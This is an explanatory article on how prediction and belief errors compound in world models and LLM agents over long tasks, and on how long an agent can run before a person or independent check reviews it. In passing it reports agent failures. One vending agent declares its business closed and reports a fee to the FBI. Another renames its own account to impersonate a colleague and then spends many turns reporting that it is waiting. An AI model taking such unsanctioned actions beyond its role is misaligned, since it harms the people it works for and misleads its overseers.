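# How World-Model Errors Grow over Long Agent Tasks, and How Long an Agent Should Run Unchecked

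## What a world model is and what counts as a long task

A world model is whatever a system uses to represent the state of its environment and predict the effects of its actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms survive by holding working models of the world in their minds and trying out actions there first. In artificial intelligence, the term is now used mostly when discussing agents, which are programs that choose an action, receive the result and choose again, sometimes thousands of times in a row. The agent bases each choice on its world model. If the model is wrong, the action may be wrong too, and it then changes the environment in ways the model does not represent.

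Ordering stock for a small shop is enough to show the problem. An agent in charge of it has to keep track of what is on the shelves, in the storeroom and still on a lorry, guess what customers will buy, and place orders that arrive days later. Agents already run some real shops. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes a San Francisco boutique where an agent named Luna picks the products and sets the prices. Andon Labs, the start-up behind it, later opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona. Researchers also use simulated shops, where they can run the same business many times. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent one vending machine and $500. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one agent 20 machines, a shared warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products for 180 simulated days. All these agents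 run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting what comes next.

### Three kinds of world model

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds the term applied to game-playing systems, video generators, language models and medical simulators. Three kinds of world model matter for long tasks.

A dynamics model is a function, learned from recorded transitions, that predicts the next state from the current state and action, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. In the shop, $s_t$ would hold the stock of every product, the cash and the orders in transit; $a_t$ would be today's purchases; and $f$ would return tomorrow's stock. Some dynamics models predict raw observations. Others first compress what the agent has seen into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change. This takes less computation but can discard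 information the agent needs for its decision.

A video world model predicts images. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates an environment frame by frame in response to navigation commands and other actions. A shop version would take footage of the storeroom and an instruction to move a crate, and produce the footage that should follow. Many video generators take no actions as input, and *World Models* proposes to call those simulators and to keep "predictive world model" for systems that forecast the result of an action. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a predictor trained on footage without action labels averages over whatever the people in the footage did. It can show what usually happens next in a shop, but not what would happen if the owner doubled the price of coffee.

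An LLM agent usually has no separate function of either sort, and its world model is mostly implicit. Text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to predict text picks up some ability to predict consequences. Zhu points to Othello-GPT, a language model trained on game sequences, as evidence that internal representations of a world can emerge in this way, but adds that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions over long horizons or under unfamiliar interventions. Pretraining gives an agent general knowledge of how shops work, but its knowledge of this shop this morning has to come from its context window (the text the model can read at once) and any notes it keeps, and text drops out of the window as a run goes on. Mona, the agent running a café with a handful of staff, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. According to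 Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the context window was the cause, because once the record of an old order has dropped out, the agent has no trace of having placed it.

### What an agent takes to be true

An agent running a shop can't see everything. It can't observe demand or deliveries in transit, and its stock records are only as accurate as the last update. An agent's belief state is what it takes to be true of an environment it can only partly see. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind.

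Control theory has a standard account of how a belief state ought to change, in two steps. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that the agent gives to state $s$ before it acts, and $s'$ for a state that may follow. After an action $a$ the agent first predicts, by pushing its old belief through the dynamics:

$$\bar{b}(s') = \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Then it updates, by giving more weight to the states that make the new observation $o$ likely, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

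$$b_{\text{new}}(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s')\, \bar{b}(s')}{\sum_{x} P(o \mid x)\, \bar{b}(x)}$$

Suppose a delivery is due today and the prediction step gives a 60% chance that the crates are in the storeroom by opening time. The agent queries the stock system, which shows no crates. If they had come, the system would still show none one time in twenty because somebody forgot to log them. The update multiplies 0.6 by 0.05 and compares the result, 0.03, with 0.4 for the case where nothing has come. The chance that the crates are there falls to about 7%, so the agent should look again at noon.

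LLM agents do not carry out this calculation explicitly, and the vending-machine agents of early 2025 often behaved as if they had skipped the second step. Backlund and Petersson found that agents running on different models would receive an expected delivery date, assume the goods had arrived on the morning of that date, and send their assistant to restock from an empty storeroom. The resulting error message should have been good evidence that the goods were late. In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent instead concluded that the business was collapsing, declared it closed, and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

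### Three errors that look alike

A shop can end up with the wrong stock because its agent predicted badly, because it was mistaken about the present, or because it made a bad decision despite being right about both. These causes are easy to confuse from the outside.

A wrong prediction is an error about what an action will do. In an episode that Willison (2026) quotes from Andon Labs' own account, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. The café did have that oven, so the mistake was in predicting what would happen to the eggs inside it.

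A wrong belief is an error about the current state of the world. The original egg order looks like one, since it makes sense only if the kitchen can cook eggs. Kimi K3, a more recent model, made a similar mistake in AutoVend. On day 170 of one run, it issued 49 restocking instructions, and the simulator rejected all of them. It had checked the warehouse and seen 4,701 units in total, but there weren't enough of the particular products it wanted.

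An agent can make a wrong choice even when its beliefs are accurate. Every visit to a vending machine in AutoVend costs 35 yuan, and the fee is listed in the agent's instructions. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to a campus machine on day 125 and again on day 126, the second time to add four units. The machine had earned 5.14 yuan of gross profit between the visits. There is no sign in the record that the agent was wrong about the fee or the stock.

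Wrong beliefs, wrong predictions and bad decisions need different remedies. Looking again at the storeroom corrects a wrong belief, and a better model or a shorter chain of predictions helps with wrong predictions. Neither helps an agent that has the facts and decides badly, which may be common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM read 95 failed runs in full and record where each first went wrong. In 42% of the runs, the first error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26% an agent had made something up, and in 11% it had misread or dropped an observation. These shares are rough, because no human annotators checked the classification, and Wang and colleagues call labelling the kind of fault the hardest part of their protocol. Adequate information in the input also doesn't guarantee a correct belief, since an agent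 can be given the right figure and work from another.

Some cases can't be classified. In another Kimi K3 run, the warehouse held 2,158 units of one product, with no recent sales of it. The agent kept reordering a standing bundle of 21 products, and it bought 80 more units of this one. The purchase order doesn't show whether the agent had lost track of the stock or knew the number and repeated the bundle anyway.

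### Rollouts, open loop and closed loop

To plan more than one step ahead, a system uses each prediction as the input for the next. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The weather model GraphCast makes medium-range forecasts this way, predicting the next values of hundreds of atmospheric variables at each step.

Take a shop with 100 bags of coffee and a model that predicts sales of 10 a day when customers really buy 12. The one-step error, meaning the error of a single prediction made from a correct starting state, is 2 bags. Now let the model run for a week without a stock count. It arrives at 30 bags while the shelf holds 16. This growing departure of a rollout or a belief from the true state is drift, and here it has reached 14 bags. (It grows by simple addition in this case; in other systems it can grow far faster, or die away.)

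The week without a count is an example of open-loop prediction, in which the system predicts many steps without new observations. In a closed loop, it observes the environment and updates after each step. If someone counts the coffee every evening, the error never exceeds 2 bags, even though the model itself hasn't improved. Engineers get much of this benefit from model predictive control, in which the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes, and plans again.

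An LLM agent nominally operates in a closed loop, because every tool call returns a result. But how much that feedback helps depends a good deal on whether the agent looked at the right thing, as with Kimi K3's warehouse total, and whether it retained what it observed. On day 163 of an AutoVend run, the simulator rejected four of GLM-5.3-Flash's instructions, each of which called for four units of a product that had only three left. The agent sent the three units to one site. On day 168 it issued the same four impossible instructions again.

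### How long is a long task?

The horizon is the number of steps, or the stretch of time, over which a system chains its predictions or actions. There are several ways to count it:

- Steps, usually actions or tool calls.
- Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
- Clock time, from start to finish.
- Human expert time, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the same task.
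- Changes to outside systems, such as payments, sent messages and edited records.

Simulated tasks also have a length in simulated time. A typical *Vending-Bench* run took up to 2,000 messages, about 25 million tokens and five to ten hours of real time, during which months could pass in the simulated business.

These measures can give very different lengths for the same task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. The run was fairly long in steps, at 98 actions, but took 22 minutes. An engineer would probably have needed only a few minutes, plus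 however long Alex took to reply. The agent made only two changes to outside systems, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, and both were harmful. Because both came before the waiting began, a cap of 50 steps would have saved some tokens but would not have prevented either change.

Another problem with step counts is that they partly measure failure. An agent that keeps retrying can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. But a high count may equally reflect diligence. Over the same 180 simulated days in AutoVend, Kimi K3 averaged 517 tool calls and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3,950. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with the most money, about 309,000 yuan compared with Kimi K3's 92,000.

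Human expert time is a property of the task, so it stays the same however the agent performs. It is the unit of the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next unit of task length, given that it hasn't failed so far. This rate can vary considerably with the choice of unit.

### Autonomy and the unchecked interval

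Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, define autonomy as the share of decisions an agent makes without a person. They distinguish it from the horizon and from how often a person checks in. In their trial, they had an agent reproduce a published machine-learning result over ten days, with a person checking in once a day. The agent woke 211 times, lost its context and resumed from files 47 times, and escalated 25 matters.

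The unchecked interval is how much work an agent may do before a person or something else independent of it checks the result. In the ten-day trial, a separate model session with no memory of the conversation reviewed plans and evidence 30 times and made 7 critical findings, so it checked some of the work well before the next human visit. Its independence is debatable because it came from the same tier of model as the session it reviewed. An agent that recounts its own storeroom closes the loop between its world model and the actual stock, but the recount is not an independent check. A highly autonomous agent can still have a short unchecked interval. For example, a shop agent might make every purchasing decision alone while an auditor compares each invoice with the shelves.

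A late check is much less useful for irreversible actions, such as making a payment or sending a message. An action is irreversible if its effects remain even when the agent's own state goes back to an earlier copy. Restoring the agent can make matters worse. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that resumes from a saved copy may issue the same payment again.

Before handing over the ordering, the shop owner therefore has to decide how much the agent may do before a person or another system checks its work. The limit could be a day, twenty orders or a sum of money, and choosing the unit is part of the decision. The right limit depends on how quickly the agent's picture of the shop goes wrong, how much time or money a check takes, and how much a bad order costs once it has gone through. Approving every order would save the owner little work, while checking once a quarter could let the agent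 overstock napkins for months.

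## How fast prediction errors can grow

The errors in the coffee forecast added up because each day's error carried over to the next day unchanged. In other systems, earlier errors shrink or grow as they carry over. Over a long run, whether they shrink or grow usually matters more than the size of the one-step error.

### Rollouts: errors that fade, add up or multiply

Suppose a dynamics model makes a one-step error of at most $e$ from any correct starting state. After $n$ steps the error $E_n$ has two parts. One is the fresh error of the latest prediction, which is at most $e$. The other is the error already present a step earlier, which has now passed through the dynamics once more. If a single step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $K$, then

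$$E_n \le K E_{n-1} + e$$

and a rollout that starts from the correct state satisfies

$$E_n \le e\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

The Lipschitz constant $K$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the bound for environments that involve chance. There, the distance between two probability distributions is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. They also proved that $K$ can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. The benefit is limited, because a model that damps differences that the real system amplifies must be wrong about some states, which raises $e$.

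With $e = 0.01$ the bound takes these values:

| $K$ | An example in a shop | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Milk, if a tenth of the stock spoils each day | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Napkins that sit in the storeroom | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | A customer base that grows 10% a day by word of mouth | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When $K < 1$, the error never exceeds $e/(1-K)$, however long the rollout, but when $K > 1$ it eventually grows exponentially. The three systems look much the same after ten steps, so a short test gives little evidence of which one an agent is in.

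The bound can be far higher than the actual error. Asadi and colleagues give the example of two robots on neighbouring squares of a grid with obstacles. Both try to move up, but one hits a wall, and the distance between them doubles, so $K = 2$. After 50 steps, the bound is about 11 trillion squares, even though the actual error can't exceed the size of the grid. The bound is exact for linear, deterministic systems. In other systems, a $K$ above 1 means only that errors may grow exponentially.

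For a planner, errors in the predicted total reward matter more than errors in the predicted states. The simulation lemma, a classic result proved by Kearns and Singh in 2002, shows that the error in predicted reward can grow with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) restates this result. The error grows this fast because a rollout is more likely to have left the true path with each step, and leaving it affects the predicted reward at all later steps. Ten times the horizon can therefore mean about a hundred times the error. The survey gives this as the reason some researchers roll their models forward for fewer than ten steps. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) proves that short rollouts reduce the error if each one branches off from a state the agent has visited. However,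 a planner with a short horizon makes short-sighted decisions.

### Imitation: errors that lead to unfamiliar places

Many agents learn by copying an expert, and their mistakes can also lead them into situations that the expert never got into and their training data don't cover. For example, a shop agent trained on a careful owner's records has no data about a storeroom with 3,000 surplus gloves.

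Let $e$ now be the chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert's, measured on states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell proved that if no single step can cost more than 1, the learner's extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $T^2 e$. This is because the learner has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability $e$, and after that mistake it may do everything wrong for as many as $T$ further steps.

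*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which this kind of growth occurs. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training, it always sees the correct previous item and makes a mistake 1% of the time. In use, it sees its own previous prediction instead, so one mistake leads to another. Over 50 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes, compared with 0.5 if errors did not compound.

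Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes where the training data come from:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

The learner is now taught what to do after its own mistakes. The bound becomes $uTe$, where $e$ is the error rate on the learner's own states and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with the horizon $T$. Otherwise, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. The improvement therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable, like a surplus of milk, rather than permanent, like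 a non-refundable payment to the wrong supplier.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound, which researchers had for years taken as a reason to avoid pure imitation, resulted in large part from how the learner was scored. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action, and which is also the usual loss for training language models. With this loss, an imitator of a deterministic expert can keep error growth linear using demonstrations alone, provided that it applies one policy at every step and can represent the expert's policy. If the total reward has a fixed range, the bound does not depend on the horizon. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer horizons did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

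Text generators have not always done so well. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) tested a small version of GPT-2 by having it continue Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens, and found that its accumulated error grew almost quadratically. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it made about 61% more errors than it would have if errors had not accumulated. The paper measured error as departure from another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and not as factual mistakes. The tested model was also very old and small, and may simply have been unable to represent its target.

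Errors can grow faster for robots, because a learner choosing among words can often match the expert exactly, while one choosing a joint angle is nearly always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that damps disturbances when left alone. They construct two systems that look the same in the demonstrations, and an imitator that copies the expert closely enough to do well on the demonstrations destabilises one of them. In their simulation, every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no commands. Executing four or eight actions between observations reduced the growth, and demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations can also reduce it. If the system is unstable, no method that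 learns from demonstrations alone avoids exponential growth.

### Belief tracking: errors that the world washes out

Unlike a rollout, an agent that tracks a belief state gets an observation at every step. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) shows when these observations keep the agent's errors within limits. The agent knows the true dynamics, but the system it tracks, such as motorway traffic, has too many possible states for an exact belief. At each step the agent predicts and updates its belief using the two formulas given earlier, then replaces the result with a simpler belief that it can store. This replacement adds an error of at most $e$.

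Chance in the environment works against the accumulation. Take any two states the environment might be in now. If both can lead to some of the same next states, then to that extent it stops mattering which of the two was the real one. Boyen and Koller define the mixing rate $\gamma$ as the size of this overlap for the pair of states $i$ and $j$ that overlap least:

$$\gamma = \min_{i,j} \sum_{k} \min\left[P(k \mid i),\, P(k \mid j)\right]$$

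They proved that each transition multiplies the inherited error by at most $1-\gamma$. (Error here means relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) A new observation does not increase the expected error and may reduce it. The expected total after any number of steps is therefore at most

$$e + (1-\gamma)e + (1-\gamma)^2 e + \dots \le \frac{e}{\gamma}.$$

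This is the same series as for rollouts, with $1-\gamma$ in place of $K$. If $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the expected error never exceeds 0.1.

In a café, the length of the queue at nine o'clock has little bearing on its length at noon, so a wrong belief about it soon stops mattering. But a miscount of a box of napkins that nobody touches persists until someone recounts them. The number of napkins does not mix at all, so $\gamma$ is zero and the theorem gives no upper bound.

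Even when $\gamma$ is above zero, it can be too small to help. Boyen and Koller consider independent switches that flip at random. If there are 20 switches and each flips with probability 0.05 per step, each switch alone has a mixing rate of 0.1, but the rate for all 20 together is at most about one in ten million. The rate returns to 0.1 if the agent's stored belief treats the switches as independent. The guarantee weakens when parts of the environment influence one another, especially when one part influences many others. The bound is also an average over possible observations, so the error may be large for a while after a very unlikely series of observations, though later transitions shrink it again.

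The result assumes correct dynamics and a correct update, but neither is guaranteed for LLM agents. The vending-machine agents, for example, misread evidence that their goods were late.

### Independent steps: when one mistake is enough

For some tasks the size of an error is beside the point, because a single wrong step spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened at the others, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. The longest task that succeeds with probability $s$ has

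$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At $p = 0.99$ an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at $p = 0.999$ it has an even chance of completing 693. Anyone who needs more than an even chance gets much less. At $p = 0.999$, a 90% chance of success allows about 105 steps and a 99% chance about 10.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who has long argued for world models over language models, used this formula to argue against LLMs. An LLM is autoregressive, meaning it produces one token at a time and takes its own earlier tokens as input. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially towards zero. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the line "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)" from his slides.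 According to Brown University (2026), he still sees the LLM approach as essentially a dead end, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop world models instead.

He calls this exponential divergence in his slides, a term that is easy to misread. The chance of a flawless answer falls exponentially with its length, but the expected number of wrong tokens, $ne$, grows only linearly, like the coffee error. At $e = 0.01$, a 1,000-token answer has about ten wrong tokens on average and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having none. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether ten wrong tokens matter.

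The algebra is undisputed, but it depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

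The assumption of no recovery is the easiest to attack. An LLM that reasons in text can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and replace it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. A commenter made this point in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed* and thought that it settled the matter. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, in which the system has some chance of returning at each step. Call that chance $r$. The probability of being on track after $n$ steps is then

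$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

If each step has a chance $e = 0.01$ of introducing an error and a chance $r = 0.1$ of correcting an earlier one, the probability of being correct in Miranda's model levels off at about 91%. LeCun's formula gives 0.7% after 500 steps. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because only Miranda's model counts an answer that went wrong and was later corrected as a success, but for most purposes that is the right way to count. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test and does not fit it to data. It suits systems in which something reveals the error, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. It fits less well when an error can't be undone, as when an agent has already paid the wrong supplier.

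A defender of LeCun in the same forum discussion argued instead that the longer a model runs on its own output, the less its input resembles anything in its training data, and that nothing guarantees it will behave sensibly on such input. This is Ross and Bagnell's problem, and it doesn't depend on errors being independent. The defender conceded that a model can learn to carry on after a small grammatical slip, because the internet is full of such slips followed by correct text. Recovery should be harder to learn in scientific writing, because scientists rarely publish their false starts.

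In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that tokens are not all equally likely to be wrong. Drawing on earlier measurements, they estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens, the key tokens, depend on distant context, and they argue that the rest become nearly certain as context accumulates. Reliability would then depend on the number of key tokens, $k$, and hardly at all on the total length, $n$. If $k$ stays at 9% of the text, reliability still decays exponentially, but about eleven times more slowly. The decay is slower than exponential only if $k$ grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. They offer that as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the error rates for key tokens and other tokens together on one benchmark.

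Independence is the least important of the assumptions, because the chance that every step is right always equals the product $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$, whether or not errors are independent. Here $h_t$ is the hazard rate at step $t$, the chance of an error at that step given that all earlier steps were right. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) restate their model in this form in *The Architecture of Errors*, and they accept that long tasks stay hard wherever the number of hard decisions grows with length. As tasks get longer, the chance of success falls exponentially if the hazard rate is constant, more slowly if it declines, and faster if it rises.

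The error rate per step can rise as a task gets longer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models without tools, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that repeat one simple operation: shifting each letter of a string along the alphabet, adding long integers, or multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The assumption of constant, independent errors fitted the results badly for all 19 combinations of model and task they analysed. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to some length, then collapsed faster than any exponential. The collapse came between 7 and 344 steps, far below the amount of text these models can read at once, and its cause is still unknown. For work of this kind, LeCun's formula underestimates accuracy on short tasks and overestimates it on long ones.

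So the argument doesn't hold for LLMs in general, but it fairly describes a system that gets no feedback, can't undo its actions and must get every step right.

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

The formula can also support optimism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from LeCun's assumptions and solve for the task length at which a model with step accuracy $p$ has success rate $s$. The answer, their Proposition 1, is $\ln s / \ln p$. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 138, though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of short questions. The next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. The length of task a model completes can therefore grow exponentially even while its step accuracy seems to be levelling off.

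The conclusion depends on the assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues use only for intuition. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

The formula is also a poor way to set a limit because small differences in step accuracy change the horizon so much. An agent with 99.9% step accuracy has a 50% horizon of 693 steps, while one with 99.8% has a horizon of 346. In a test of 1,000 steps, the first would make one mistake on average and the second two, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. Measuring success on long tasks directly takes more work, but it avoids extrapolating from step accuracy.

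### Which law fits a given system

A single agent's errors can follow several of these laws at once. In the shop, errors about milk fade, errors about napkins remain until someone counts the napkins, and a payment to the wrong supplier is a failure as soon as it goes out. It therefore makes sense to ask the following questions about each part of a job separately.

- Does one wrong step ruin the result, or only make it somewhat worse? If it ruins the result, the product formula applies, and the number to count is the number of steps that could really go wrong. If not, the size of the error matters, and the growth factor $K$ decides how it develops.
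- If two copies of the environment started slightly apart and received the same actions, would they move together or apart? Moving together means that errors have a ceiling. Moving apart means that even an excellent one-step model is good for only a limited number of steps.
- Does the agent observe the very thing it may be wrong about, and does it use what it sees? If it does, the time since the last good observation matters more than the length of the whole run.
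- After a mistake, is the agent still in a situation that its training covered, and can it get back cheaply? With two yeses, costs should grow roughly in line with the length of the run. Otherwise they can grow with its square, and in robot control exponentially.
- Is the agent as accurate late in a run as it was at the start? If its error rate climbs, a test on short tasks will overstate how long it can safely work.

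## Measuring drift in learned dynamics models

Theory gives upper bounds on how fast prediction errors can grow, but the bounds are often loose. To find out how fast errors grow in a particular dynamics model, an engineer has to compare the model's rollouts with what really happened.

### How to measure drift

The procedure needs only recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions from the real system:

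1. Set aside some whole trajectories before training. A test set of single steps from trajectories that the model has trained on would make it look too accurate.
2. Start the model from a recorded state, feed it the actions that the agent really took, and let it run on its own predictions.
3. Measure the error at every step, repeat from many starting states, and plot the median and a high percentile against the horizon.
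4. Plot the same curves for a trivial predictor, such as one that always predicts the average state.
5. Mark the largest error that the task can tolerate. The model is usable up to the step where the high percentile crosses that line.

The coffee forecast drifts by 2 bags a day, so an owner who can tolerate an error of 10 bags can go five days without a count. If regular deliveries keep the stock swinging evenly between 0 and 100 bags, a trivial predictor that always guesses 50 is wrong by 25 bags on average. The forecast is worse than that guess from the thirteenth day without a count, which sets a second limit on how long the owner can rely on it.

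Some researchers use scores that compare the model with a baseline. Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, report the share of variance that a model explains at each horizon, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a constant guess at the average. Latent models, which predict compressed numbers, need an extra step because those numbers have no units. *SkyJEPA* (2026) describes a latent model for flying quadrotors (small drones with four propellers) in which a separate component maps the compressed numbers back to physical states. Such a component lets an engineer state the error in metres or degrees and compare it with the accuracy the task needs.

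### What shapes the error curve

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) used this procedure in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* to find out why some rollouts drift much faster than others. They built an artificial system with three state variables and one action, in which one parameter, $\rho$, controls stability and plays roughly the same role as the growth factor $K$. They also simulated a cart balancing a pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor. For each system, they trained models on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100. They compared neural networks with a linear predictor and with one that always predicted zero.

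The system's stability affected the error most. When $\rho$ was well below 1, the error soon settled at a constant level. It rose quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. Random noise increased the error but not its growth rate. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 did not notably change the growth rate either, provided the larger system was about as stable as the smaller one. On the artificial system, changing the network size or the amount of training data had little effect.

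In most cases the error levelled off only when the predictions were already useless for control, so a flat error curve doesn't necessarily mean a model is useful. Always predicting zero also gives a flat curve, and this baseline was hard to beat over long horizons even though it is useless for choosing actions. The ranking of the neural networks changed from robot to robot, so a model's good result on one system is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

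These experiments probably understate how much the choice of model can matter. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on three tasks. The error of one model, MoSim, was fairly low in the short term but then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed less with the horizon. All four were tested on the same dynamics, so the difference must come from the models, and a test of short-term accuracy would have missed it. The system being modeled also affected the error. On a task in which an object spins and then comes to rest, the error fell late in the rollout, probably because an object at rest is easy to predict.

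### Why planners find a model's mistakes

The test above uses actions that an agent has already taken, whereas a planner searches for new actions and picks those with the highest predicted reward. A plan can rank highest because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward. Researchers call the second case model exploitation.

Suppose a shop agent compares 100 pricing plans, each of which would actually earn $1,000. Its model predicts each plan's profit with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $50. The plan that looks best will have a predicted profit of about $1,125, so the model overestimates the chosen plan by about $125 even though its average error is zero. Searching more plans increases the overestimate, which rises to about $190 with 10,000 plans.

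In practice, errors are also larger in situations unlike the training data, which a planner can easily reach. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a model on data from one policy (a rule for picking an action in each state) and tested it on others. The error grew as the new policy became less like the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

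A planner usually also has a learned function that predicts the reward in each state, which adds another source of error in long plans. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) points out that this function can be accurate on real states and still give bad estimates in a rollout, where its inputs are the model's own drifting predictions. The error from these inputs can grow with the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma, while the reward function's own error grows linearly.

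An engineer therefore also needs to carry out the chosen plan and compare the real reward with the predicted one. Janner and colleagues did this for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that the two rewards were highly correlated. The model tended to underestimate the real reward on their other robots. So exploitation is avoidable, at least when rollouts are as short as theirs.

### Limiting how far the model runs

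Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats four steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store what happens.
2. Train the dynamics model on the stored data.
3. Pick stored states at random and run the model forward from each for only $k$ steps.
4. Improve the policy using these short rollouts.

Errors can therefore build up over only $k$ steps, though the tasks themselves lasted 1,000. On Hopper, raising $k$ gradually from 1 to 15 gave the best results, and keeping it at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results but were still accurate enough to learn from, while rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate. On a four-legged robot, MBPO matched in 300,000 real steps what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million.

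The first bound that Janner and colleagues derived for rollouts of this kind was best at $k = 0$, where the model is not used at all, because it assumed worst-case model error in unfamiliar states. When they replaced that assumption with the model's error under the new policy, the best $k$ became positive for a sufficiently accurate model.

The drawback of short rollouts is that the model contributes nothing beyond step $k$, so the learner has to rely on a value estimate. This estimate is a learned guess at all the reward still to come, and it can also be wrong.

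A fixed $k$ also treats every state alike. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed AdaMVE, which learns how much error to expect from each state. Let $w(s)$ be the average distance between the predicted and the real next state, $s'$ the state that really follows, and $d$ a discount factor that gives later errors less weight. The expected cumulative error over $h$ steps, $C(s,h)$, then satisfies

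$$C(s,h) = w(s) + d\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',h-1)], \qquad C(s,0)=0.$$

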